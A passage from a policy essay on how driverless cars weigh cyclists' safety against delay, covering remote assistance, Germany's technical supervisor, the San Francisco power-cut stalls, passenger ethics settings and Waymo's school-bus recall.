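Suryana is more pessimistic. One of the debatable propositions that accompany the doctoral thesis is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, drivers won't feel responsible for any car that is good enough to relax in. That is probably too strong, but it fits the Tesla owners, who were most vigilant with the system they trusted least.

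Better interfaces can therefore narrow the gap between blame and control, but they are unlikely to close it. A driver who takes six seconds to respond isn't negligent just because the average is under three. The fair solution is to shift some of the blame by holding the manufacturer responsible when a failure leaves less time than a slow but attentive driver needs.

### Preventing a crash and making a moral choice

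Nearly all of this evidence is about overrides that prevent crashes. When a car steers towards a motorcyclist, the driver and the designers want the same outcome, and the override corrects a factual error in the software. When the car is behind the cyclist, there may be no factual error to correct, and the driver may instead disagree with the priorities programmed into the software.

The simulator study did not measure moral disagreement of this kind. The software already planned to overtake, the instructions allowed it, and participants couldn't slow down to wait behind somebody. The 2025 Tesla paper assessed only expectations about safety. The 2024 paper covered some differences in driving style, such as one owner's wish for the car to speed up with the surrounding traffic. Neither paper examined whether drivers had overridden the car for someone else's sake, or what people outside the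 car thought of the result.

An override to prevent a crash has to be fast, and almost any driver's judgement is good enough for it. But a decision to cross the double line should be slower, and a fast reaction time doesn't show that the driver thought about the cyclist.

Resistance from the car may also be useful. Drivers in the simulator who had to fight the wheel felt misunderstood, and rightly, because the automated car was about to hit someone. But if a commuter pulls out while a van is coming, resistance in the wheel gives them a reason to stop that they didn't have before, and they can still overrule the car if it is mistaken. George and colleagues leave situations where the car has more information than the driver to future research.

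To study moral overrides, researchers would need automation that works properly, a slow cyclist, a double line and drivers with different reasons to hurry. They could record who crosses the line, how much room they leave the cyclist, and whether the choice depends on the cyclist's situation or only on the driver's schedule. If it depends only on the schedule, the override lets drivers get their way, and the cyclist might be safer with a fixed rule.

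## Can remote staff and officials guide a driverless car?

A robotaxi has no driver who can override it, so most human input during a trip has to come from outside the car. Remote staff answer questions sent by the cars, and police officers and firefighters give orders on the street. Either group could supply a reason that the software lacks, if the car can reach a person in time and its question prompts them to give that reason.

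### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The robotaxi company Motional gave the clearest account of the steps:

1. The car meets a situation it can't settle, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, and stops safely.
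2. It sends a remote agent information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can also look through the car's outside cameras.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage.
4. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe at that moment.
5. If the agent can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody out to it.

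Waymo's cars also request advice when they could confidently continue without it but might benefit from more context. The software stays in control of the car while it waits and, according to Waymo's reply to Markey, usually resolves the question before anyone answers. When an agent does answer, the advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds".

In one of Waymo's examples, a remote assistant supplied a plan and the car's software decided when it was safe to follow it. The assistant suggested a route, but the car delayed taking it because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

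### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes. The press sometimes confuses this with remote assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) used "teleoperation" for any degree of remote human access, while Motional says its service is not teleoperation.

The distinction matters because a remote driver reacts to images that are already slightly out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres in that time, more than the gap most drivers leave when passing a cyclist.

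| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
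| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's remote staff can take control only when the car is nearly stationary. The company says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. When Waymo wrote to Senator Markey, it had never used, outside training, its tool for moving cars remotely at 2 mph.

Markey's office is also worried about what these delays mean for remote assistance, but I think that concern is overstated. An agent needs seconds to understand a scene, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference, and none of these companies relies on an agent to prevent a collision. The wait for a free agent can be far longer than these delays.

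### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires a human to approve some manoeuvres remotely. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to a human, the technical supervisor, and sends data for judging the situation. Section 1f, in the wording printed by the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house of parliament, requires the supervisor to assess the alternative manoeuvre and approve it. The supervisor may approve it only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger road safety.

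The supervisor doesn't drive the car. While the law was still being planned, Rödl & Partner, an advisory firm, explained that supervisors would be limited to releasing or specifying manoeuvres and deactivating the car, which would plan and carry out all the steering itself. A separate regulation from 2025 governs remote driving, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service.

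If a delivery van has broken down in the car's lane, next to a solid line, the car stops, proposes going around the van, and waits. The supervisor looks at the images and approves the manoeuvre if the road is clear. In effect, the penalty for crossing the line is infinite until the supervisor sets it aside for that one manoeuvre. Engineers don't have to decide in advance how much delay justifies crossing, and an investigator can find out who approved it. The research service describes the supervisor as a new party who can be liable.

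However, the procedure doesn't cover a car following a moving cyclist. It begins when the car can continue only by breaking a rule, and this car can legally continue at 15 km/h for as long as the cyclist keeps moving. It would therefore never stop and request help from the supervisor. If the cyclist got a puncture and stood in the lane, the supervisor could get involved.

Section 1e doesn't require a car to request permission when the only problem is that obeying a rule has become unreasonable. Parliament had good reason not to make cars stop in the lane for every slow cyclist, but a car can request permission while it is still moving. The law addresses only the conflict between obeying a rule and making no progress at all, so it leaves out most of the everyday cases in which people disagree about what a car should do.

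There is also little experience to learn from. Germany allows driverless vehicles only in individually approved areas, and by May 2026 nobody had introduced them there in significant numbers.

### How many people does a fleet need?

One person can assist many cars because each car needs help only occasionally. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each asks for help twice an hour, and each request occupies a person for one minute. The number of people busy at any moment is then

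1,000 × 2 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 33

The company needs a few more than 33, because requests don't arrive evenly. If something makes every car send requests ten times as often, the company needs about 333.

A fleet of working cars can come close to a standstill if too few people are on duty to help them. Suppose the company has 40 people on duty, comfortably enough for a normal day, and cars stand still while they wait. During the tenfold surge, a car drives for about two minutes after each answer before it needs help again. The staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, one being helped and 22 in the queue. Only about 80 of the 1,000 cars are moving at any moment.

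Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, 70 agents could answer at most 1.4 requests per car per hour. At 20 seconds each, they could answer at most 4.2. Waymo doesn't disclose how many requests its cars actually send. At the same ratio of agents to cars, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty, though the company expects requests per mile to keep falling.

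The averages also don't show the worst case. A company can use past data to plan for a busy Friday evening, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send remote staff the same request within minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the affected area went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

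Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that some signals failed as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent could answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up in ordinary traffic, so some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

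The city's records better show the effect on other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended service. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also thinks its staff recorded far fewer incidents than occurred, because they had more urgent things to do.

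Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing arithmetic supports that diagnosis. But the cars were also designed to ask for confirmation, a choice made when the fleet was small. Each request was reasonable by itself. In the calculation of what an answer is worth, the burden of asking was fixed, but in a surge it rises with every car that joins the queue.

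Stalled cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case. Correctly telling one car to proceed doesn't help much if another robotaxi is blocking the junction.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross junctions with dark signals with fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. One decision about a whole region can replace thousands of requests about single junctions. That seems right for a question that nearly always has the same answer, but it would be a poor way to handle questions whose answers depend on who is in the car or on the road.

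### Orders from police and firefighters

According to the SFMTA, a firefighter who needs a robotaxi to move first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter speaks to the company through a microphone and speaker on the outside of the car. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that the firefighter can drive it out of the way. Each attempt takes time away from the emergency.

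During the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Earlier, on one afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, sets much shorter limits. KQED reports that it required companies, by 1 July 2026, to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. It also lets emergency officials send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

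San Francisco already sent less formal "avoid the area" messages before the new standard. On the night of the power cut, it sent one about a working fire at 5:32 pm and another at 5:37 pm, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew heading to the fire. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the first message. Under the new two-minute rule, Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5:34 pm.

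The deadline applies to the company's instruction, though, and a car that is blocked by traffic or waiting for a remote agent may be unable to follow it. The message also has to reach the cars without someone at the company reading it first. In March 2026, city departments asked Waymo to connect their notices directly to its software, but its representative wouldn't commit to that during the hearing.

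Officials are better placed than drivers or remote assistants to act for people outside the car. A firefighter can act for a patient waiting for an ambulance, and has the authority to direct traffic in ways the ordinary rules forbid. The car doesn't need to weigh the patient's needs against its passenger's delay, because the firefighter is entitled to make that decision and has already made it.

This works only when an official is present or knows about the problem. A farmer waving traffic back from a loose horse has no hotline to call and can't draw a geofence. Designers could have the car ask a remote agent what the farmer wants, because letting any bystander with a raised hand command the car directly would be risky.

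### Mistakes and missing figures

All seven companies told Markey that their software could refuse unsafe advice. But his report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The companies' assurance is probably sound when the sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is weaker when the car requests help interpreting something. If the car's software can't determine whether a rule applies, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, and its obstacle check may allow an illegal manoeuvre.

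Markey's office asks whether the agent in this case had a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them on the road rules in the places its cars drive. One incident isn't enough to tell whether these agents make more mistakes than those in the United States.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility also kept confidential any crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, while Motional said it had had none. Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it has published the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

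Waymo argues that the withheld data would give competitors insight into its engineering and its plans for growth. This is a fair reason to protect some operating manuals, but a much less persuasive one for withholding the location and length of stops on public streets, which the SFMTA wants for earthquake planning. It is also hard to see how regulators could judge whether a company has enough staff for an emergency without knowing how many help requests its cars send on an ordinary day.

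### Do remote staff make moral judgements?

Most of the work the companies describe is interpreting scenes. Waymo's agents check whether a car is clean or occupied and suggest paths around obstacles. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles, and the share has since fallen to about 6% as the software has learned to avoid them. These tasks have right answers, and the companies assess their staff accordingly. Waymo measures whether agents are correct, and Motional measures whether they complete the request. Both also measure how long agents take, so an agent who stopped to consider what a cyclist is owed would score worse on time.

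Agents may also lack the information they need to make a moral judgement. Motional's agents can't see or hear inside the cabin, and Zoox's have no access to riders' personal information. There are good privacy reasons for these limits. But an agent advising the car behind the cyclist would know how close the car was to the bicycle and nothing about the passenger, who might be late for a meeting or seriously ill. Tesla's staff can talk to riders who ask for help, so some systems could pass on a passenger's reasons if the company wanted them to.

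Some of the work involves more than reading the scene. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so a person decides whether an exception is acceptable. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it was setting up a kind of triage for operational problems. If one stalled car is blocking an ambulance and another is blocking a bus full of commuters, staff make a moral choice when they decide which to deal with first. That choice probably affects people more than any decision an agent makes about a single junction.

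Companies could extend this to the case of the slow cyclist, and they already have most of what they would need. An answer usually takes seconds, and the car may be able to wait for minutes. If each question took a minute, the roughly 510 conflicts a day assumed earlier for Waymo's Californian rides would require 8.5 hours of staff time, about one person's shift. Slow cyclists, unlike traffic lights that have lost power, are spread across times and places, so they are unlikely to cause a surge in questions.

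At present, cars request help mainly when they are uncertain about what is happening or how to proceed. The car behind the cyclist may be uncertain about neither, so it would need a different trigger, which could be a drop in the driver's score in the Delft supervisor. The agent would also need permission to approve a manoeuvre that breaks the law. German law provides for this when a car is blocked, but not when it is slow.

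Without such permission, the agent will always tell the car to stay behind, so contacting the agent achieves nothing. With it, the agent could easily end up taking the blame that Elish describes. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and an agent who expects that will rarely approve an illegal pass, however good the reasons. If a company wanted its agents to use their judgement, it would have to accept responsibility for reasonable approvals that turn out badly and tell agents in advance what counts as reasonable. It would therefore have to decide beforehand, at least roughly, how much delay justifies crossing the line.

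## Who should be able to change a car's priorities after deployment?

A company that tells its remote staff how much delay justifies crossing a double line may choose the wrong figure, or one that becomes wrong as more people cycle. Someone then has to change it, and that could be the passenger, the company that runs the software, or the public through its legislators and regulators. The passenger knows most about the trip and the company knows most about the software, but the public is the only one of the three that includes the cyclists affected by the figure.

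### A dial for the passenger

An ethics setting is a control that lets users change how a car weighs their own interests against other people's. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe one for unavoidable crashes. On the altruistic setting, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and on the egoistic setting, it does the reverse. On the impartial setting, it gives every life equal weight and tries to minimize deaths.

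Since a real car can only estimate who will die, they also propose a dial that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and the other person's life gets 1 − x. In their example, swerving endangers the passenger and going straight endangers somebody on the road. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the option with the lower result.

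| Dial (x) | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it goes straight | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Go straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |

The risks in the last two rows are identical, so the dial alone determines who is put in danger.

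Jason Millar argued in 2015 that a machine can act as a person's moral proxy, and that designers should leave such choices to the user where they reasonably can. Contissa and colleagues, who cite Millar, add that the law may excuse a driver on grounds of necessity for staying on course and killing several pedestrians if swerving would have killed the driver. The excuse is much weaker for a programmer who makes the same choice, because the programmer isn't in danger. With a dial, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice, although in advance, so the excuse may apply again. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and insurance would presumably cost more on the egoistic setting.

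This argument doesn't apply to the commuter behind the cyclist, because necessity requires a danger of serious bodily harm and the commuter only risks being late for a meeting. A dial for ordinary driving would also take effect far more often than one for crashes. At a setting of 0.6, every time the car overtook someone, the planner would give a risk to that person two-thirds the weight of the same risk to the passenger.

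### Why people might want a setting they can't change

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that a mandatory setting that minimises harm would make everyone better off, even though each person would be tempted to choose a selfish one. The table shows how this could happen with two car users, using made-up yearly risks of death per million. A selfish setting lowers the user's own risk by 1 and raises the other user's by 2.

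| | Other user chooses impartial | Other user chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose impartial** | You 4, other 4 | You 6, other 3 |
| **You choose selfish** | You 3, other 6 | You 5, other 5 |

Each user is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the other user does. So both choose it and end up with a risk of 5, although both would have a risk of 4 if they both chose the impartial setting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither user can reach 4 by changing only their own car, but a law requiring everyone to use the impartial setting gets both of them there.

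Surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016 suggest that the temptation is real. According to Contissa and colleagues, participants were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths, even at their passengers' expense, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law that would require all cars to minimise deaths. This is awkward for Gogoll and Müller, because people who dislike the mandatory setting may keep driving by hand. If automated cars are much safer overall, those people could lose more safety than the setting would have given them.

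The argument also depends on who bears the extra risk. Suppose that of the 2 points a selfish setting adds, only 0.5 falls on the other car user and 1.5 falls on a cyclist. If both car users choose selfish, each has a risk of

4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5

which is better than 4, while the cyclist's risk rises by 3. The two car users now have no selfish reason to accept a mandatory setting. The case for it has to rest on fairness to the cyclist, who never had a dial to turn. This is probably the better argument anyway, but it isn't the one that promises everybody a gain.

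Defenders of personal settings can reply that a mandatory setting overrides people's choices on a matter of life and death. An old man might prefer to die rather than have his car kill a child, but an impartial car might not respect that wish if his grandson were sitting next to him. This reply is strong when the harm falls on the person choosing, but much weaker when it falls on a stranger. A law could therefore set a minimum level of protection for others and let passengers choose to give them more.

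*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a similar compromise, in which the law mandates the default settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. The trade-off remains without these settings, however, and an engineer will decide how to weigh the competing priorities if neither the user nor the law does.

### Learning from overrides, ratings and requests

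A car could infer its user's priorities from their behaviour, since few people will want to type in a number to set them. The usual method is to work out which priorities would make that behaviour likely.

Take the illustrative costs from earlier, where overtaking beats staying behind if W, the penalty for crossing the line, is below 40. Suppose the car begins by treating 20, 40 and 60 as equally likely values for its owner's own W. It also assumes that an owner would order it to overtake 88% of the time if their W were 20, 50% of the time if it were 40, and 12% of the time if it were 60. The owner now orders it to pass a cyclist. The probability that their W is 20 rises to

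0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12) = 0.59

and the probabilities of 40 and 60 become 0.33 and 0.08. The average estimate falls from 40 to about 30, so if the car acts on it, next time it will overtake without an order.

So one morning when the owner was running late has changed how the car treats every double line. Designers can make the car learn more slowly by assuming that owners are more erratic, but then it needs more trips to learn a real preference. The kidney studies suggest some caution is sensible, since people often reversed their answers when the choice was close.

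A driver who does nothing is also hard to interpret. They may approve of the car's driving, or they may be looking at the scenery, as some of the Tesla owners were. A designer who counts every uninterrupted minute as approval will train the car to treat the most inattentive owners as the most satisfied.

Ratings have a different weakness in that they reduce a whole trip to one number. If a passenger gives four stars out of five to a trip with perhaps a hundred manoeuvres, the rating doesn't show whether they deducted a star because the car waited behind a cyclist or because the seats smelled.

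Spoken requests are better in this respect, because people can give a reason and say how long the request applies. The car should disregard "I'm late today" once the trip ends but keep following "always leave cyclists more room" on later trips. But the software has to interpret the request correctly. In the Delft test, telling GPT-4.1 that the passenger was in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, which few passengers would expect.

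### Matters of taste and risks to others

This kind of learning is fairly harmless when the person who gives the feedback is also the one affected by the result. The table sorts some settings by who a bad choice would harm.

| Setting | Who mainly bears the cost | Who could reasonably change it |
|---|---|---|
| How gently the car brakes for a distant red light | Passenger | Passenger |
| Following distance on a motorway | Passenger, down to a safe minimum | Passenger, above that minimum |
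| Room left when passing a cyclist | Cyclist | Passenger, but only to leave more |
| When to cross a double line | Cyclist and oncoming drivers | A public authority |

Above a safe minimum, following distance is mostly a matter of taste. Some people feel sick in a car that keeps closing up and backing off, and others hate leaving a gap that somebody might cut into. But a two-second gap that a lorry driver won't notice may frighten a cyclist, so the car needs to identify what it is following before it applies its owner's preference.

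Passengers' feedback, like drivers' overrides, is a better record of long waits than of close passes. Suppose passengers complain about one long wait in 10 and one close pass in 100. Software designed to minimise complaints will then accept up to ten close passes to avoid one long wait, even if every passenger would say, when asked, that close passes are worse.

Small changes of this sort can add up without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company sends out an update every month, and each one reduces the room that its cars leave for cyclists by 2%. No single step looks alarming. After two years, a gap of 1.5 metres has become

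1.5 × 0.98²⁴ = 0.92 metres

Testers will miss this drift if they compare each version only with the previous one, so they should also compare each version with the one the authorities first approved.

Some people will also try to manipulate a fleet that learns from everyone. If 1,000 users would honestly put W at 45 and the company uses the average, its cars wait behind the cyclist. If another 150 people organise and all answer 0, the average falls to 39 and every car starts to cross the line. Using the median would prevent this, because it would still be 45. But the median can also ignore a minority's honest answers. If 80% of respondents want cars to leave cyclists 1 metre and the 20% who cycle want 2 metres, the average is 1.2 metres and the median is 1 metre.

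### How a company corrects a whole fleet

A company can change its cars' behavior without waiting for them to learn from passengers. It can write new software, test it and send it wirelessly to every car, usually starting with a few. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so no private owner can refuse an update or forget to install it.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of how well this works, because the right behaviour was never in dispute. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are on or off. Waymo described what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

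| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that predicts other road users' behaviour in a new way |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
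| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Two of the software's priorities were to keep the car stopped for a school bus and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. Both were in place before August and hadn't caused this problem. But the new prediction method sometimes led the software to calculate that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, so the car moved off to clear the way.

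A change to another part of the software made keeping buses moving take priority over children crossing the road, although nobody had decided that it should. A car's behaviour can change while its list of priorities stays the same, so an update to the prediction software can invalidate an earlier ethics test. This makes it a problem to approve a car's priorities once and then leave the engineers to improve everything else.

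The fix stopped the software from putting the second priority above the first. Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide on the fix and another 18 to install it everywhere. That is much faster than changing a law, but cars still drove without the fix for most of the first school weeks of autumn, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault. Waymo filed the recall after it had finished installing the fix.

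The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from media reports, which its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists as the reason for the October investigation. Waymo's own monitoring had detected the September case, which the company later used to date the start of the fault.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

The fix didn't end the violations. Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations by 20 November. Some of these may have involved cars that were still waiting for the fix, since the rollout lasted until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations after that date.

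In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. After the test, the district recorded two or three more violations. A short test reveals little about rare failures. If a car handles n buses without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. So after 100 perfect stops the failure rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate a fleet that met 100 stopped buses a day would illegally pass about three of them.

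The case of 12 January had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car stopped for the school bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A better set of priorities wouldn't have helped, because the car had responded correctly until the agent gave it the wrong answer.

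In November 2026 NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix could still have reduced the rate of violations a lot or hardly at all, because the periods before and after it aren't equal. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA's count may cover most of the following year. If violations had continued at the same rate for ten months after the fix, five in every six would have come after it.

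The exact figures would settle this, but NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. If that account is complete, the company may have solved the problem in about six months, though it took more than one attempt. NHTSA is still asking questions and has not yet found that the fix failed.

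Pickford, speaking for the Austin school district, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet should be better than people at learning from tickets, because one ticket can lead to a correction in thousands of cars. But the company has to find the cause first, and until it does, every car with the same software can repeat the mistake.

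Human drivers are not a high standard here. Cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of the total. Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This may well be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

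### Narrowing where the cars may drive

A company can also respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from the situations that trigger it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the software was fixed, but Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman accuses the company of choosing to keep putting schoolchildren in avoidable danger. The essay also quotes Waymo's defence that its cars have a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do.

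If that figure also applies around schools, removing the cars might make children less safe, because people would take some of the same trips in cars driven by humans. This argument deserves serious consideration, but the company that would lose the fares also holds the evidence, and a district lawyer cannot check it.

Waymo has accepted such limits in other cases. According to an NHTSA recall notice, its software let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April 2026, before it had a full remedy, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. It also restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to another NHTSA notice.

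That second problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November 2026, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. Three more followed on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles without a software remedy ready. Rivers reports that Waymo issued a separate recall the same day for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them, a fault it had already fixed.

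These cases suggest that a company should be free to make its cars more cautious immediately, and a public authority needs the power to do the same when the company won't. Neither has to know the cause of a fault to keep cars off a freeway. Loosening a limit is different, because other people bear the risk if the company's fix doesn't work.

They also leave a gap that matters for the car behind the cyclist. The recall system deals with safety defects. If Waymo or a competitor lowered W from 41 to 39 in a routine update, its cars would start crossing double lines nationwide, and the public might never learn about the decision unless someone was hurt or ticketed. A company that changes how its cars weigh one person's risk against another's time should at least have to publish the change beforehand.

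### Revising the weights in public

If legislators set the weights in an ethical goal function, as Reed and colleagues proposed, changing them would be much like changing a speed limit. Gros and colleagues' feedback loop would help legislators find out when the weights are outdated.

Nobody has yet done this for cars, so the details are undecided. Suppose the number of cyclists in a town has doubled, and residents complain that robotaxis pass cyclists too often. The companies would report how long their cars wait behind cyclists, how often they cross the lane line to pass, and how much room they leave. A panel of residents could study these figures, hear from cyclists and bus drivers, and recommend new weights. The minister would decide whether to adopt them, and the companies would test the new version and install it by a fixed date.

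This would take months at best. For W, the delay is mostly an advantage because it gives people time to argue and makes it harder for a brief campaign or a week of bad headlines to change every car. But it would be far too slow for a fault like the one with the school buses, where a company should act first and explain afterwards.

A public process can also be unfair to people who are outnumbered. Cyclists, wheelchair users and children who walk to school are minorities on most roads, and a panel that mirrors the population will contain few of them. Giving them extra seats helps, but somebody has to decide which groups get them. A simpler protection is a limit that no vote on weights can override, such as a minimum passing distance. Legislatures protect some rights from ordinary majorities in the same way.

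Local weights would also make cars harder to predict. If one town sets W at 30 and the next sets it at 50, a car will treat the same double line differently on either side of the boundary, and cyclists who have learned to predict it will have to learn again. National weights are easier to test and to learn, even if they suit some towns badly.

### What regulators will be able to see

People can revise a car's priorities sensibly only if they know what the car has been doing. The UN rules agreed in 2026 rely heavily on such knowledge. They depend more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

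The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but they can't count as adopted under the underlying treaty before late January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft regulation only on 28 July, and that countries have six months from the notice to object. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International was therefore too early when it wrote, after the forum's decision, that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, so the regulation won't bind Waymo's American fleet in any case.

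The European Union takes part in the forum, and a paper from the Council of the EU lists the regulation among the proposals for the June vote. The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, already require manufacturers to report on safety in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a yearly report. Much of that system is not yet in effect, and in 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027.

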